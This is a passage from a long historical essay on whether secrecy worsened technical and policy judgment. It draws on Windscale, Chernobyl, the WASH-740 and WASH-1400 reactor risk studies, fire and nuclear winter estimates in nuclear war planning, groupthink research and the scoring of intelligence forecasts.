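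Contact with the United States had not stopped completely, and it helped to limit the damage. In 1947 Terence Price, a new recruit at the Harwell research laboratory, calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and radioactive air went up the chimney. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, because nobody could filter two tons of air a second. Price took his calculation to his superiors, and it reached Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, who returned from a trip to America convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then construction was so far advanced that the filters had to go at the top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". Two large plumes of radioactive material still escaped in 1957, but Hampshire judges that the accident would have been far worse without the filters. Although the program was closed, Price's warning succeeded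 because he could take it past Owen.

The government appointed William Penney, then a principal customer for Windscale's plutonium, to lead an inquiry. According to the abstract of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, his committee sat from 17 to 25 October and interviewed 37 people. It concluded that the operators had applied the second heating "too soon and too rapidly". It praised their response to the fire and strongly criticized the organization around them.

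Prime Minister Harold Macmillan thought Penney had written the report with "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness", and refused to publish it. The government instead issued a shorter public account, with an introduction in which Macmillan partly blamed errors of judgment by unnamed staff. Reporters tried to identify them, and at least one person they named had been absent throughout the accident. Lorna Arnold, the official historian, later concluded that the accident "had become inevitable" and that the operators had behaved with courage. According to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*, her book contradicts the government's version.

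Accounts differ on whether the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, supported this suppression. Nuclear Engineering International reports that it wanted full publication, while the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* states that Macmillan ordered a rewrite after members of the authority raised concerns. Both could be true if the members disagreed. Macmillan's motive is clearer, since Sun quotes a passage in which he worried that publication might endanger "our chance of getting Congress to agree" to renewed nuclear cooperation.

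Officials tried to recall every copy of the report, yet they gave information from the inquiry to an American atomic energy team, according to the Los Angeles Times. The secrecy therefore did little to protect technical information from foreigners. Officials also withheld the report from Christopher Hinton, who was one of the people best placed to use its full findings because he by then headed the electricity industry that would run Britain's new nuclear power stations. The suppression came after the fire, so it could not have caused it. Some lessons still got through, and the government reorganized nuclear safety and created an independent inspectorate in 1960.

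On 29 September 1957, eleven days before operators discovered the Windscale fire, a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The Soviet government did not acknowledge the explosion until the late 1980s, so for three decades engineers who stored similar waste in other countries had no official account of what had gone wrong.

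### Chernobyl, 1986

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted this account but changed their view after new evidence emerged. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, reprints the findings of a Soviet commission that had compared the reactor with the country's own safety standards.

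The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow neutrons and boiling water to carry away heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, so when more of it turned to steam, the chain reaction could speed up and produce still more steam.

The control rods had a separate flaw. They absorbed neutrons, so lowering them into the core should have stopped the reaction, but each rod had a length of graphite attached beneath it. When a rod started from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. For several of the 18 seconds that full insertion took, an emergency shutdown could increase the power there instead of reducing it.

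Both problems were worst when operators had withdrawn most of the control rods. Soviet engineers measured the control remaining in the core as an equivalent number of rods, called the "operating reactivity margin". They had years of warning about both problems.

| Date | What Soviet specialists learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | Leningrad Unit 1 had an accident and released radioactivity after running with a very low margin | The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel |
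| May 1976 | A ministry commission recognized that the design was responsible | It sought a faster shutdown system, which the reactors still lacked in 1986 |
| 1980 | The design institute found that a lower margin made the reactor less stable | The institute used the study in safety analysis for later units |
| Late 1983 | Startup tests at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl Unit 4 showed that inserting rods could raise the power | The chief designer informed the RBMK plants and promised changes, but did not make them |

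The unit that showed the rod problem in 1983 was the same one that exploded in 1986.

After the Leningrad accident, the people running other RBMK plants never learned its real causes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, new regulations required operators to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods, but staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the purpose was to keep power evenly distributed across the core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown itself could be dangerous when the margin was low. At Oak Ridge, Feynman had refused to give rules without reasons because he feared this kind of misunderstanding. The RBMK's designers also gave the operators no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 meters from the controls took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

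The Ignalina finding reached the plants but had little effect. The IAEA advisers report a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and after a while people apparently forgot the matter. Even the chief designer's proposed limit on withdrawing rods was too weak, since the Soviet commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

The Chernobyl test was meant to show whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down. The operators intended to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the power fell almost to zero and they could restore it only to 200. They continued anyway. A calculation after the accident put the margin just before the test at eight rods. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms signaled a rapid rise in power, and six seconds after that a signal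 indicated that a fuel channel had burst.

The IAEA's advisers considered the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", though they did not claim to know what started the surge. They thought a falling flow of cooling water had also contributed. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who oversaw the test, disputed this in Nuclear Engineering International, arguing that the automatic controls had coped with the falling flow and that recorded power had not risen. He went to prison over the accident, so he had reason to blame the design, but other engineers could check his argument against the power record.

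Lack of knowledge was only part of the cause of the Chernobyl accident. The designers had accepted the steam problem partly because doing so let them extract more energy from the fuel. They had also designed the protection system to keep electricity flowing to the grid, so in most emergencies it reduced power gradually rather than stopping the reactor. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without the test that the operators were attempting in 1986. Until 1984 the nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that ran the Soviet weapons program.

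The operators share the blame. The previous day they had run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for hours, apparently on purpose, and during the test they changed the procedure on the spot. The IAEA's advisers still call the operators' critical actions "most ill judged", but think it likely that nobody in the control room knew the margin during the crucial minutes.

Soviet experts did not mention the rod flaw in Vienna, but they did release data on the reactor's condition. Some foreign analysts found that steam alone could not easily account for such a fast surge and suggested that the rods had added to it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders with partial data had found a hidden design flaw in little more than a year, though unlike a reviewer before the accident, they knew that something had gone badly wrong.

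INSAG-7 states that independent review would "surely" have exposed the design's deficiencies. But Soviet specialists had already found the main ones, so such a review would probably have helped more by creating pressure to fix them than by finding them.

### Classification or poor communication?

Oak Ridge is the hardest case to explain without classification. Los Alamos had the knowledge, and Segrè saw where it applied in a single visit. Once the colonel heard the reason, he changed the rule. Haste also made the plant more dangerous, because staff were learning the chemistry while others planned full production. But a hurried project that wasn't secret could have asked a physicist for advice without a colonel's permission.

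A poorly understood procedure, too few instruments and almost no written guidance could have caused the Windscale fire even in an unclassified program. American secrecy may have slowed British learning, but the British already knew about the energy stored in the graphite. Secrecy mattered more after the fire, as it did after Kyshtym, where it kept even the existence of the accident from people who might have learned from it.

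The two warnings before Chernobyl failed for different reasons. Someone chose to give plant managers a false or at least incomplete explanation of the Leningrad accident, so "poor communication", which is close to the phrase INSAG-7's advisers use, is an inadequate description. That choice required control over information, but not necessarily a formal classification order. The Ignalina warning reached the plants but came to be taken less seriously, much as happened to warnings about the shuttle's seals under what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Wider publication might have brought in critics who kept pressing the issue. But it might have changed little, since the IAEA found that the Soviet nuclear industry had failed to act on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had been public for years.

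## What did closed studies of reactor accidents and nuclear war leave out?

In March 1957, a few months before the Windscale fire, the Atomic Energy Commission published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Congress wanted an estimate of the harm a power reactor accident could do because it was writing a law on who would pay after a nuclear disaster. The report assumed a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth as much as a large plant today. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, the worst accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage.

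The AEC had much less evidence about how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the agency polled experts and put the chance at roughly one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Bartel (2016) adds in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some experts refused to give a number because doing so would encourage the belief that one could be calculated.

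### The update that the AEC withheld

In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for an update of the study. One member expected better containment buildings and safety systems to produce more favorable results. Frank Pittman, who ran the AEC's reactor research, had warned that applying the same methods to larger reactors might produce worse ones. The update's results were worse, with a worst case of 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage.

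The AEC then tried to show that such an accident was extremely unlikely. One calculation, based on scarce operating data, could show only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors could have two a year. A second calculation, based partly on judgment, put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in ten million billion per reactor per year. The AEC's regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

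The AEC withheld the update because the update was flawed and because of how the public might react. Although the document was not classified, the AEC refused to release it, first to antinuclear groups and then to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, whom it promised a new study instead. In 1973 a lawyer for the groups threatened to sue, and the AEC released the document.

Withholding the update was mostly concealment, since officials knew what it contained. But it also protected from challenge the overconfident belief, still held by many insiders, that the chance of a meltdown was one in a million. Outsiders could not see that the AEC's own attempts to calculate the probability had given answers that differed by a factor of 20 trillion.

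Some people inside the AEC were skeptical of very low probability estimates. General Electric, which built reactors, claimed that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance was less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, called this "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Engineers can easily get such tiny figures by multiplying the failure rates of separate devices as if nothing could disable them together. Suppose each of two backup pumps has a 1 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance mistake, both will fail about one time in 900. A shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

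### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study. His team used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces it back to the valves, pumps or human errors that could cause it. Analysts could combine failure rates along these paths to estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened.

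AEC leaders wanted the study to favor nuclear power. A staff member's notes record the general manager's hope that it would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, a commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, said he was against the study if it showed the loss of even one human life. Rasmussen won the commission's full approval in May 1973 with a rough estimate he made before doing much of the fault-tree work. In September he told Congress that he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

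Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) before the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was finished. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over civilian reactor safety in January 1975 and published the study later that year. The study, also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

| Estimate | Deaths in the worst case | Chance per reactor per year |
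|---|---|---|
| WASH-740, 1957 | 3,400 | About one in a million, from a poll of experts |
| Update, mid-1960s, released in 1973 | 45,000 | No usable figure |
| Rasmussen's rough estimate, May 1973 | 1,400 soon after the accident | One in 10 billion |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | 3,300 soon after the accident | About one in a billion |

The study surprised the agency that sponsored it, which had wanted reassurance. It put the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, 50 times the figure insiders had been repeating, although it estimated that most meltdowns would kill nobody. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure, rather than the giant pipe breaks that regulators had worried about most.

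The study's executive summary emphasized that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. Its main charts of fatalities counted only deaths soon after an accident. By the study's own figures, an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause fewer than ten such deaths but about 170 cancers a year for decades, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted 30 years. The cancers appeared elsewhere in the summary, but anyone who relied on the charts would have missed most of the harm.

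### What the Lewis review found

In 1977, after a congressman complained that the summary was misleading, the NRC appointed seven experts, including critics and defenders of the study, to examine it. The physicist Harold Lewis chaired the group. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the study's method. They could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the stated uncertainties were "greatly understated".

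WASH-1400 estimated that its probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. Lewis and his colleagues thought this range was too narrow, and blamed scarce data, poor statistics and inadequate treatment of failures with a shared cause. They also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 1975 a worker's candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled several safety systems at once.

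Reviews for the utilities' research institute (EPRI) agreed with Lewis's group on most points. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too pessimistic, whereas Lewis's group thought nobody could tell whether it was too high or too low. Both found the error range too narrow, and the *Comparison* put the shortfall at a factor of 13.

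Publication alone had not fixed these problems. The study team had released a draft in 1974 and received about 90 letters of comment, but reviewers had little time and could rarely trace a calculation through the text, which had no index. Many of the people competent to check it worked for the reactor industry, where Lewis and colleagues thought there were "surely some inhibitions". One company found 45 deficiencies in the draft and reported that 34 of them remained in the final version. In one case, the study stated that the strontium level in a small river would be well below the legal limit after contaminated groundwater entered it. Lewis's group used the study's own numbers and calculated that the level would be ten times the limit.

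Lewis's group found that critics' responsible comments were "immersed in a sea of others" that lacked evidence or expertise, and that part of the NRC staff had responded with something like a siege mentality. Open review works only if someone can tell good objections from bad ones and has enough authority to make the program answer the good ones. The Lewis group had that authority because the NRC had commissioned it.

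In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement accepting the Lewis report's findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of an accident as reliable. It ordered staff to send out the study only with the Lewis report attached, and to keep using the study's method to compare risks where the data were good enough.

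Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and a series of human errors. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting WASH-1400's findings about both. Those findings had been public for more than three years, so secrecy cannot explain why regulators had done so little about them.

Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in 2015 that the study's accident frequencies had proved "more or less right". The record since 1975 gives this some support. Five large power reactors have had major meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is five times the study's estimate and at the edge of its stated range. The comparison is crude, because the study did not cover Chernobyl's type of reactor, and three of the meltdowns happened at Fukushima in Japan after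 one tsunami. But Lewis's group thought the study had handled such shared causes badly.

### Blast without fire

American planners made a larger omission when they estimated the effects of nuclear war. Fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, found in *Whole World on Fire* that later war plans counted only blast damage. She argued that this led the government to build far more warheads than its own war plans required. Planners who ignore fire will assign more weapons to a target that fire would have destroyed anyway.

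The omitted fire damage could be very large. Lynn Eden estimates that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage, according to Stanford FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. If that held equally in every direction, the fire would cover four to 25 times the area. In her main example, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes over the Pentagon and sets fire to 45 to 60 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's review of *Whole World on Fire* (2005).

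Eden blames the omission of fire damage mainly on organizational routines rather than secrecy. The Air Force had long aimed at particular factories and bases, and it wanted to know whether a bomb would knock them down. It therefore paid for blast research, collected blast data and trained blast specialists. Fire seemed too dependent on weather and the contents of buildings to predict, so research on it received much less money and fire remained hard to predict.

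Physics Today's review of *Whole World on Fire* offers a simpler explanation. The reviewer saw no conspiracy to hide the effects of fire and noted that reliable methods for calculating mass fires did not exist until the 1980s. He also objected that Eden's calculations did not use the burst height an Air Force planner would have chosen to maximize blast. But the lack of a method explains only why planners could not calculate fire damage precisely. They left it out, in effect counting it as zero, even though they had seen what fire did to Japanese cities.

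Outsiders do not seem to have had a method that planners never saw, which weakens secrecy as an explanation for the omission of fire damage. Eden concluded that expert communities outside the military had reinforced the imbalance between knowledge of blast and knowledge of fire. Researchers working for the government eventually developed a way to predict fire damage, and military planners came close to adopting it in the early 1990s but did not. By then, classification was not keeping the information from the people making the decision.

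Secrecy probably made the routine easier to maintain. The war plans and the manuals for estimating damage to targets were classified, so a fire engineer who read about Hiroshima in a library could not tell that the planners had left out fire. A good test of secrecy's role would be whether planners in other countries, working in similar secrecy, made the same choice. In her *Response to My Critics*, Eden acknowledged that she had not done archival research on the British and that her interviews with retired Russian generals produced no clear answer. On the present evidence, habit and funding explain the omission better than secrecy does, though secrecy reduced the chance that an outsider would notice it.

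### Smoke and cooling

Analysts who leave fires out of their calculations have no reason to estimate the smoke. The atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated it in 1982 in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War*, an article for the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio*. The journal had wanted an account of what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. Earlier work had concentrated on the ozone layer, but Crutzen and Birks realized that burning forests, cities and oil could produce hundreds of millions of tons of smoke. They estimated that this could cut summer sunlight at noon by a factor of between two and 150, but did not calculate how much the ground would cool.

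Scientists doing open research had missed the problem too. In 1975 the National Academy of Sciences published a study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war that considered ozone and dust but not smoke. A 1966 RAND memorandum mentioned that large fires might alter local weather but contained no further analysis of the idea. The discovery did not require secret information. Crutzen had studied smoke from burning vegetation in Brazil and recognized the importance of smoke when someone asked him about nuclear war.

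Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then calculated the cooling in *Nuclear Winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983. Their paper became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Soot high in the air absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can remain there for years. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war, temperatures in continental interiors fell to between −15°C and −25°C, even in summer. An attack on cities with only 100 megatons also had severe effects, because cities contain so much that can burn.

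The TTAPS group modeled the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without oceans to supply heat or winds to carry it. The group stated this limitation, and other scientists soon tested how much it mattered. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had used a three-dimensional model that included oceanic heat. They found summer cooling over land of roughly 10 to 15°C, with much milder effects in winter. In *Foreign Affairs* they wrote that the original prediction of global apocalypse now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", but they still thought the cooling could ruin harvests.

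Open review therefore corrected a large error in about three years, while the Air Force's doubtful map of Bravo's fallout stayed in the government's standard handbook for more than two decades. But openness also helped spread the early estimate. Sagan described nuclear winter in a popular magazine two months before the *Science* paper appeared, and argued elsewhere that about 500 to 2,000 warheads might be enough to cause it. Many people remembered those claims better than the revisions.

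In January 1991, shortly before Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells, Sagan warned that smoke from such fires could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky at noon and cooled the Persian Gulf region by several degrees. But little of it reached the stratosphere, and the disruption he had warned of did not happen. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

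The failure counts against his confidence about how high the smoke would rise. It is weaker evidence about burning cities, because hundreds of separate well fires do not produce the single powerful updraft of a firestorm. Later wildfires supported part of the theory. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia entered the lower stratosphere, and satellites tracked it as sunlight warmed the soot and lifted the smoke to about 23 kilometers within two months. Those fires put about 0.3 million tons of smoke into the stratosphere, far less than the war scenarios assume.

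### The dispute over burning cities

Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock of Rutgers University, Toon and their colleagues applied modern climate models to a smaller war. They assumed that India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons over cities, and that five million tons of soot reached the upper atmosphere. In their simulations, average global temperatures fell by about 1.25°C, and some of the cooling lasted for a decade.

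In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos reexamined the scenario by simulating the fires rather than assuming how much soot would rise. In their model, most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove, and they judged significant global cooling "highly unlikely". Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the Los Alamos group had modeled a suburban part of Atlanta with too little to burn, and had not simulated a firestorm. The Los Alamos group ran further cases and stood by its conclusion. In 2020 scientists at Livermore found that the answer depended heavily on how much fuel the cities contained, and that only intense fires could send enough soot upward to cool the climate.

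A Los Alamos result might once have stayed in a classified report, but Reisner's group published its assumptions in an ordinary journal, so Robock and his colleagues could identify the one they thought was wrong. Outside physicists cannot yet examine the assumptions behind the laboratory's recent calculation of the Bravo explosion in the same way. Publication has not settled the disagreement, because nobody can test the models by burning a modern city. The two sides differ over how cities burn, a subject that military planners neglected for decades.

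In *Nature Food* in 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would kill about 360 million people directly, and that famine could kill more than five billion if the war put 150 million tons of soot into the stratosphere. The famine estimate depends on the disputed quantity of soot, and on assumptions about how well countries would adapt and whether they would keep trading food. But if it is even roughly right, an estimate that counted only direct deaths would miss more than nine-tenths of the total.

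Congress asked the National Academies for an independent assessment, which they published in 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. Their committee examined the sequence from the choice of targets through fires and smoke to effects on climate, crops and society. It did not endorse either side's estimate. It found large uncertainties at many stages, including how much material would burn, how much soot the fires would produce and how high the soot would rise. It called for better data and systematic comparisons between models. The United Nations has appointed its own panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against creating the panel.

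## Do closed groups judge worse than open ones?

The planners who left fire out of their damage estimates worked among colleagues who made the same omission. In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis proposed a general explanation for why capable groups make bad decisions that no member stops. He called it groupthink, the tendency of a cohesive group to put agreement ahead of critical judgment. He suggested that one cause was insulation from outside experts, which secrecy laws can impose. Psychologists have since tested the theory on historical decisions and in laboratories, and other researchers have scored thousands of forecasts by people with and without access to secrets.

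### Janis's theory

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) summarizes the conditions that Janis thought dangerous. The members are strongly attached to the group, hear little from outside experts and have no methodical way of weighing information. Their leader pushes a preferred solution, and they are under stress and see little hope of finding a better one.

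Janis expected the members of such a group to believe that they were morally right and couldn't fail, to explain away warnings and to stereotype their opponents. They would keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for agreement. Some would become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group would then consider few alternatives and neglect the risks of the one it preferred. According to The Psychologist, it would also make little use of experts and prepare no contingency plans.

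### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured nearly 1,200. President Kennedy had approved the plan after weeks of meetings with a small circle of advisers, and Janis made that decision his leading example of groupthink.

The Bay of Pigs plan relied on beliefs that specialists could have checked. Its supporters hoped the landing would encourage Cubans to rise against Castro. They also thought the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but the planners had moved the landing site to a place about 80 miles from the mountains, across swamps.

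Need-to-know rules excluded many of the people best qualified to object to the Bay of Pigs invasion. The CIA did not officially tell Robert Amory, who ran its own analysis branch, about the plan. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, heard of it and asked to have his Cuba specialists study it, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were supposed to know. The men who had planned the operation therefore also judged its chances. Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who attended the meetings as a White House adviser, later wrote that need-to-know had "the idiotic effect of excluding much of the expertise of government". The *New York Times* had already reported on the exiles' training, and Castro was expecting an attack.

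The missing knowledge existed outside the group. An American pollster, Lloyd Free, had found in 1960 that a large majority of urban Cubans supported Castro. But Kennedy might not have listened. Senator J. William Fulbright told the group in person that the invasion was a mistake, and Schlesinger objected in memos, though he said little in the meetings. Both men argued mainly that the invasion was wrong or would damage the country's reputation, whereas a Cuba specialist could have told Kennedy that it would not work.

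Some doubts inside the Bay of Pigs program never reached President Kennedy clearly. A CIA history released decades later shows that in November 1960 the agency's planners thought such a landing could not be achieved without American forces. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave an early version of the plan a "fair" chance of success. The officer who chose the word later said he had meant about 30 percent, but civilian readers took it as encouragement.

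Secrecy alone does not explain the Bay of Pigs failure, because many of the same advisers met in secret during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which Janis considered a model of good decision-making. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in specialists, and had subgroups criticize each other's proposals. Even so, the group did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons, and it greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops there. Its procedures helped it choose a cautious policy, but they could not correct these errors because no one in the group had the facts.

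### What the experiments found

Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998) reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. In one, by Flowers (1977), small groups played school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups consisted of friends and others of strangers, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Flowers trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to encourage discussion. Groups whose leaders pushed their own solution proposed fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

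The table shows the same pattern in other experiments. The historical column relies mainly on two studies that Esser describes, one of eight decisions and the other of ten.

| Proposed cause | Laboratory studies | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak support or none | Did not predict groupthink |
| Insulation | One study, with mixed results | One of the best predictors in the study of eight decisions |
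| A leader who pushes a solution | Four studies in favor, one mixed | Another of the best predictors in that study |
| No methodical procedure | Three studies in favor, one finding no effect | Part of a group of organizational faults that predicted groupthink in the study of ten |
| Stress or threat | Mixed | Did not predict groupthink |

Janis thought cohesion was the most important cause of groupthink, so the lack of support for its role seriously weakened his theory. In several experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, perhaps because people find it easier to disagree with friends.

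Moorhead and Montanari's 1986 experiment is the only laboratory study of insulation and the one most relevant to secrecy. Insulated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted. But contrary to his predictions, they also felt more vulnerable than other groups and consulted experts more often. One study with mixed results is very little evidence for a claim that people often treat as settled.

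Secrecy reduces the number of people to whom a group must answer, which could worsen its judgment even if it has all the expertise it needs. In 1991 Kroon and colleagues had groups play prison administrators dealing with a riot. Groups whose members expected to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, but they took fewer risks and made better decisions. A second study found similar effects among men but not women.

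*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, reports experiments in which groups made the bad decisions that Janis predicted. The researchers gave some groups a shared label to make them cohesive, and told some that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Groups with both the label and the threat decided badly, but so did groups with neither. Groups with both did better when they had an excuse for failing, which suggests that they had decided badly partly because they were protecting the group's self-image.

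In their 1998 review, Turner and Pratkanis conclude that researchers rarely find the full pattern of groupthink Janis described. They also conclude that few experiments have produced poor decisions, and that none has confirmed his sequence, in which causes lead to symptoms and symptoms lead to defects in decision-making. They find it ironic that so many textbooks accepted a theory about uncritical agreement without much evidence. Esser reviewed largely the same studies and thought it was too early to decide whether to keep the theory.

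The historical studies have their own weakness, because researchers usually know how a decision turned out before they look for symptoms of groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the presidential commission's report on the Challenger launch and found twice as many signs of groupthink as signs against it. But the report contained errors that Vaughan later found, which even careful coding could not correct.

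### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004 blamed "group think" for errors in prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons programs. Analysts shared a presumption that the programs existed, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and played down evidence against it. The committee also found that the CIA had kept information from analysts in other agencies who could have used it.

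In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb called U.S. intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Much of its attention went to sources, including an Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. German intelligence would not let the CIA interview him. Some CIA officers came to doubt him, but their doubts never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who presented the claims to the United Nations in February 2003. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labeled another source a fabricator in May 2002, but his reporting contributed to the National Intelligence Estimate that October.

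These were mostly failures to deliver correct findings, and rules protecting sources made them more likely. Groupthink is a less convincing explanation. The political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that Janis had written about small groups meeting face to face, whereas the Iraq judgments came from many people in several agencies. Foreign intelligence services and many independent experts also believed that Iraq had such weapons, partly because it had hidden them before, so openness might not have corrected the assumption.

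On narrower questions, outsiders did better once they saw the evidence. American officials had cited documents that appeared to show Iraq seeking uranium from Niger. The IAEA received copies in February 2003 and announced on 7 March that they were not authentic. The invasion still began less than two weeks later. Energy Department experts had also been right to doubt that the aluminum tubes Iraq bought were for enriching uranium, and the classified estimate recorded their dissent. The public version left out much of the disagreement, so voters could not tell how divided the experts were.

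### Was there groupthink at Bravo?

There is no direct evidence of groupthink at the Bravo test. Bravo is not among the ten cases that Esser lists as documented by researchers, which include Challenger and the Bay of Pigs. Merril Eisenbud recalled an influential group insisting that the Mike test had produced no fallout, which resembles one of Janis's symptoms of groupthink, but Kunkle and Ristvet dispute several of his recollections.

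The surviving record also contains disagreement that groupthink would be expected to suppress. William Ogle set his own, higher limit on the yield, and the planners rejected a proposal to relax the wind rules. The planners were wrong about the fallout cloud, but a misreading of the sparse measurements from Mike could explain that error without any pressure to agree. To demonstrate groupthink, a historian would need evidence such as minutes showing that colleagues silenced someone who raised the problem, or private notes of doubts the writer never voiced.

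### Scoring forecasts

Famous failures are a poor guide to how well closed groups usually judge. Many scholars and officials believe that critics of American intelligence generalize unfairly from a handful of cases. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that nobody can test this belief, because the agencies do not systematically score their own estimates. Scoring requires numerical forecasts of events that clearly did or did not happen.

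The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. If such forecasts come true 80 percent of the time, their average score is 0.16. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Some researchers add the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so figures from different studies are not always comparable.

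### Canadian intelligence forecasts

The best-documented forecasting record of a closed group is good. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in internal drafts of their reports, and outside specialists later judged what had happened.

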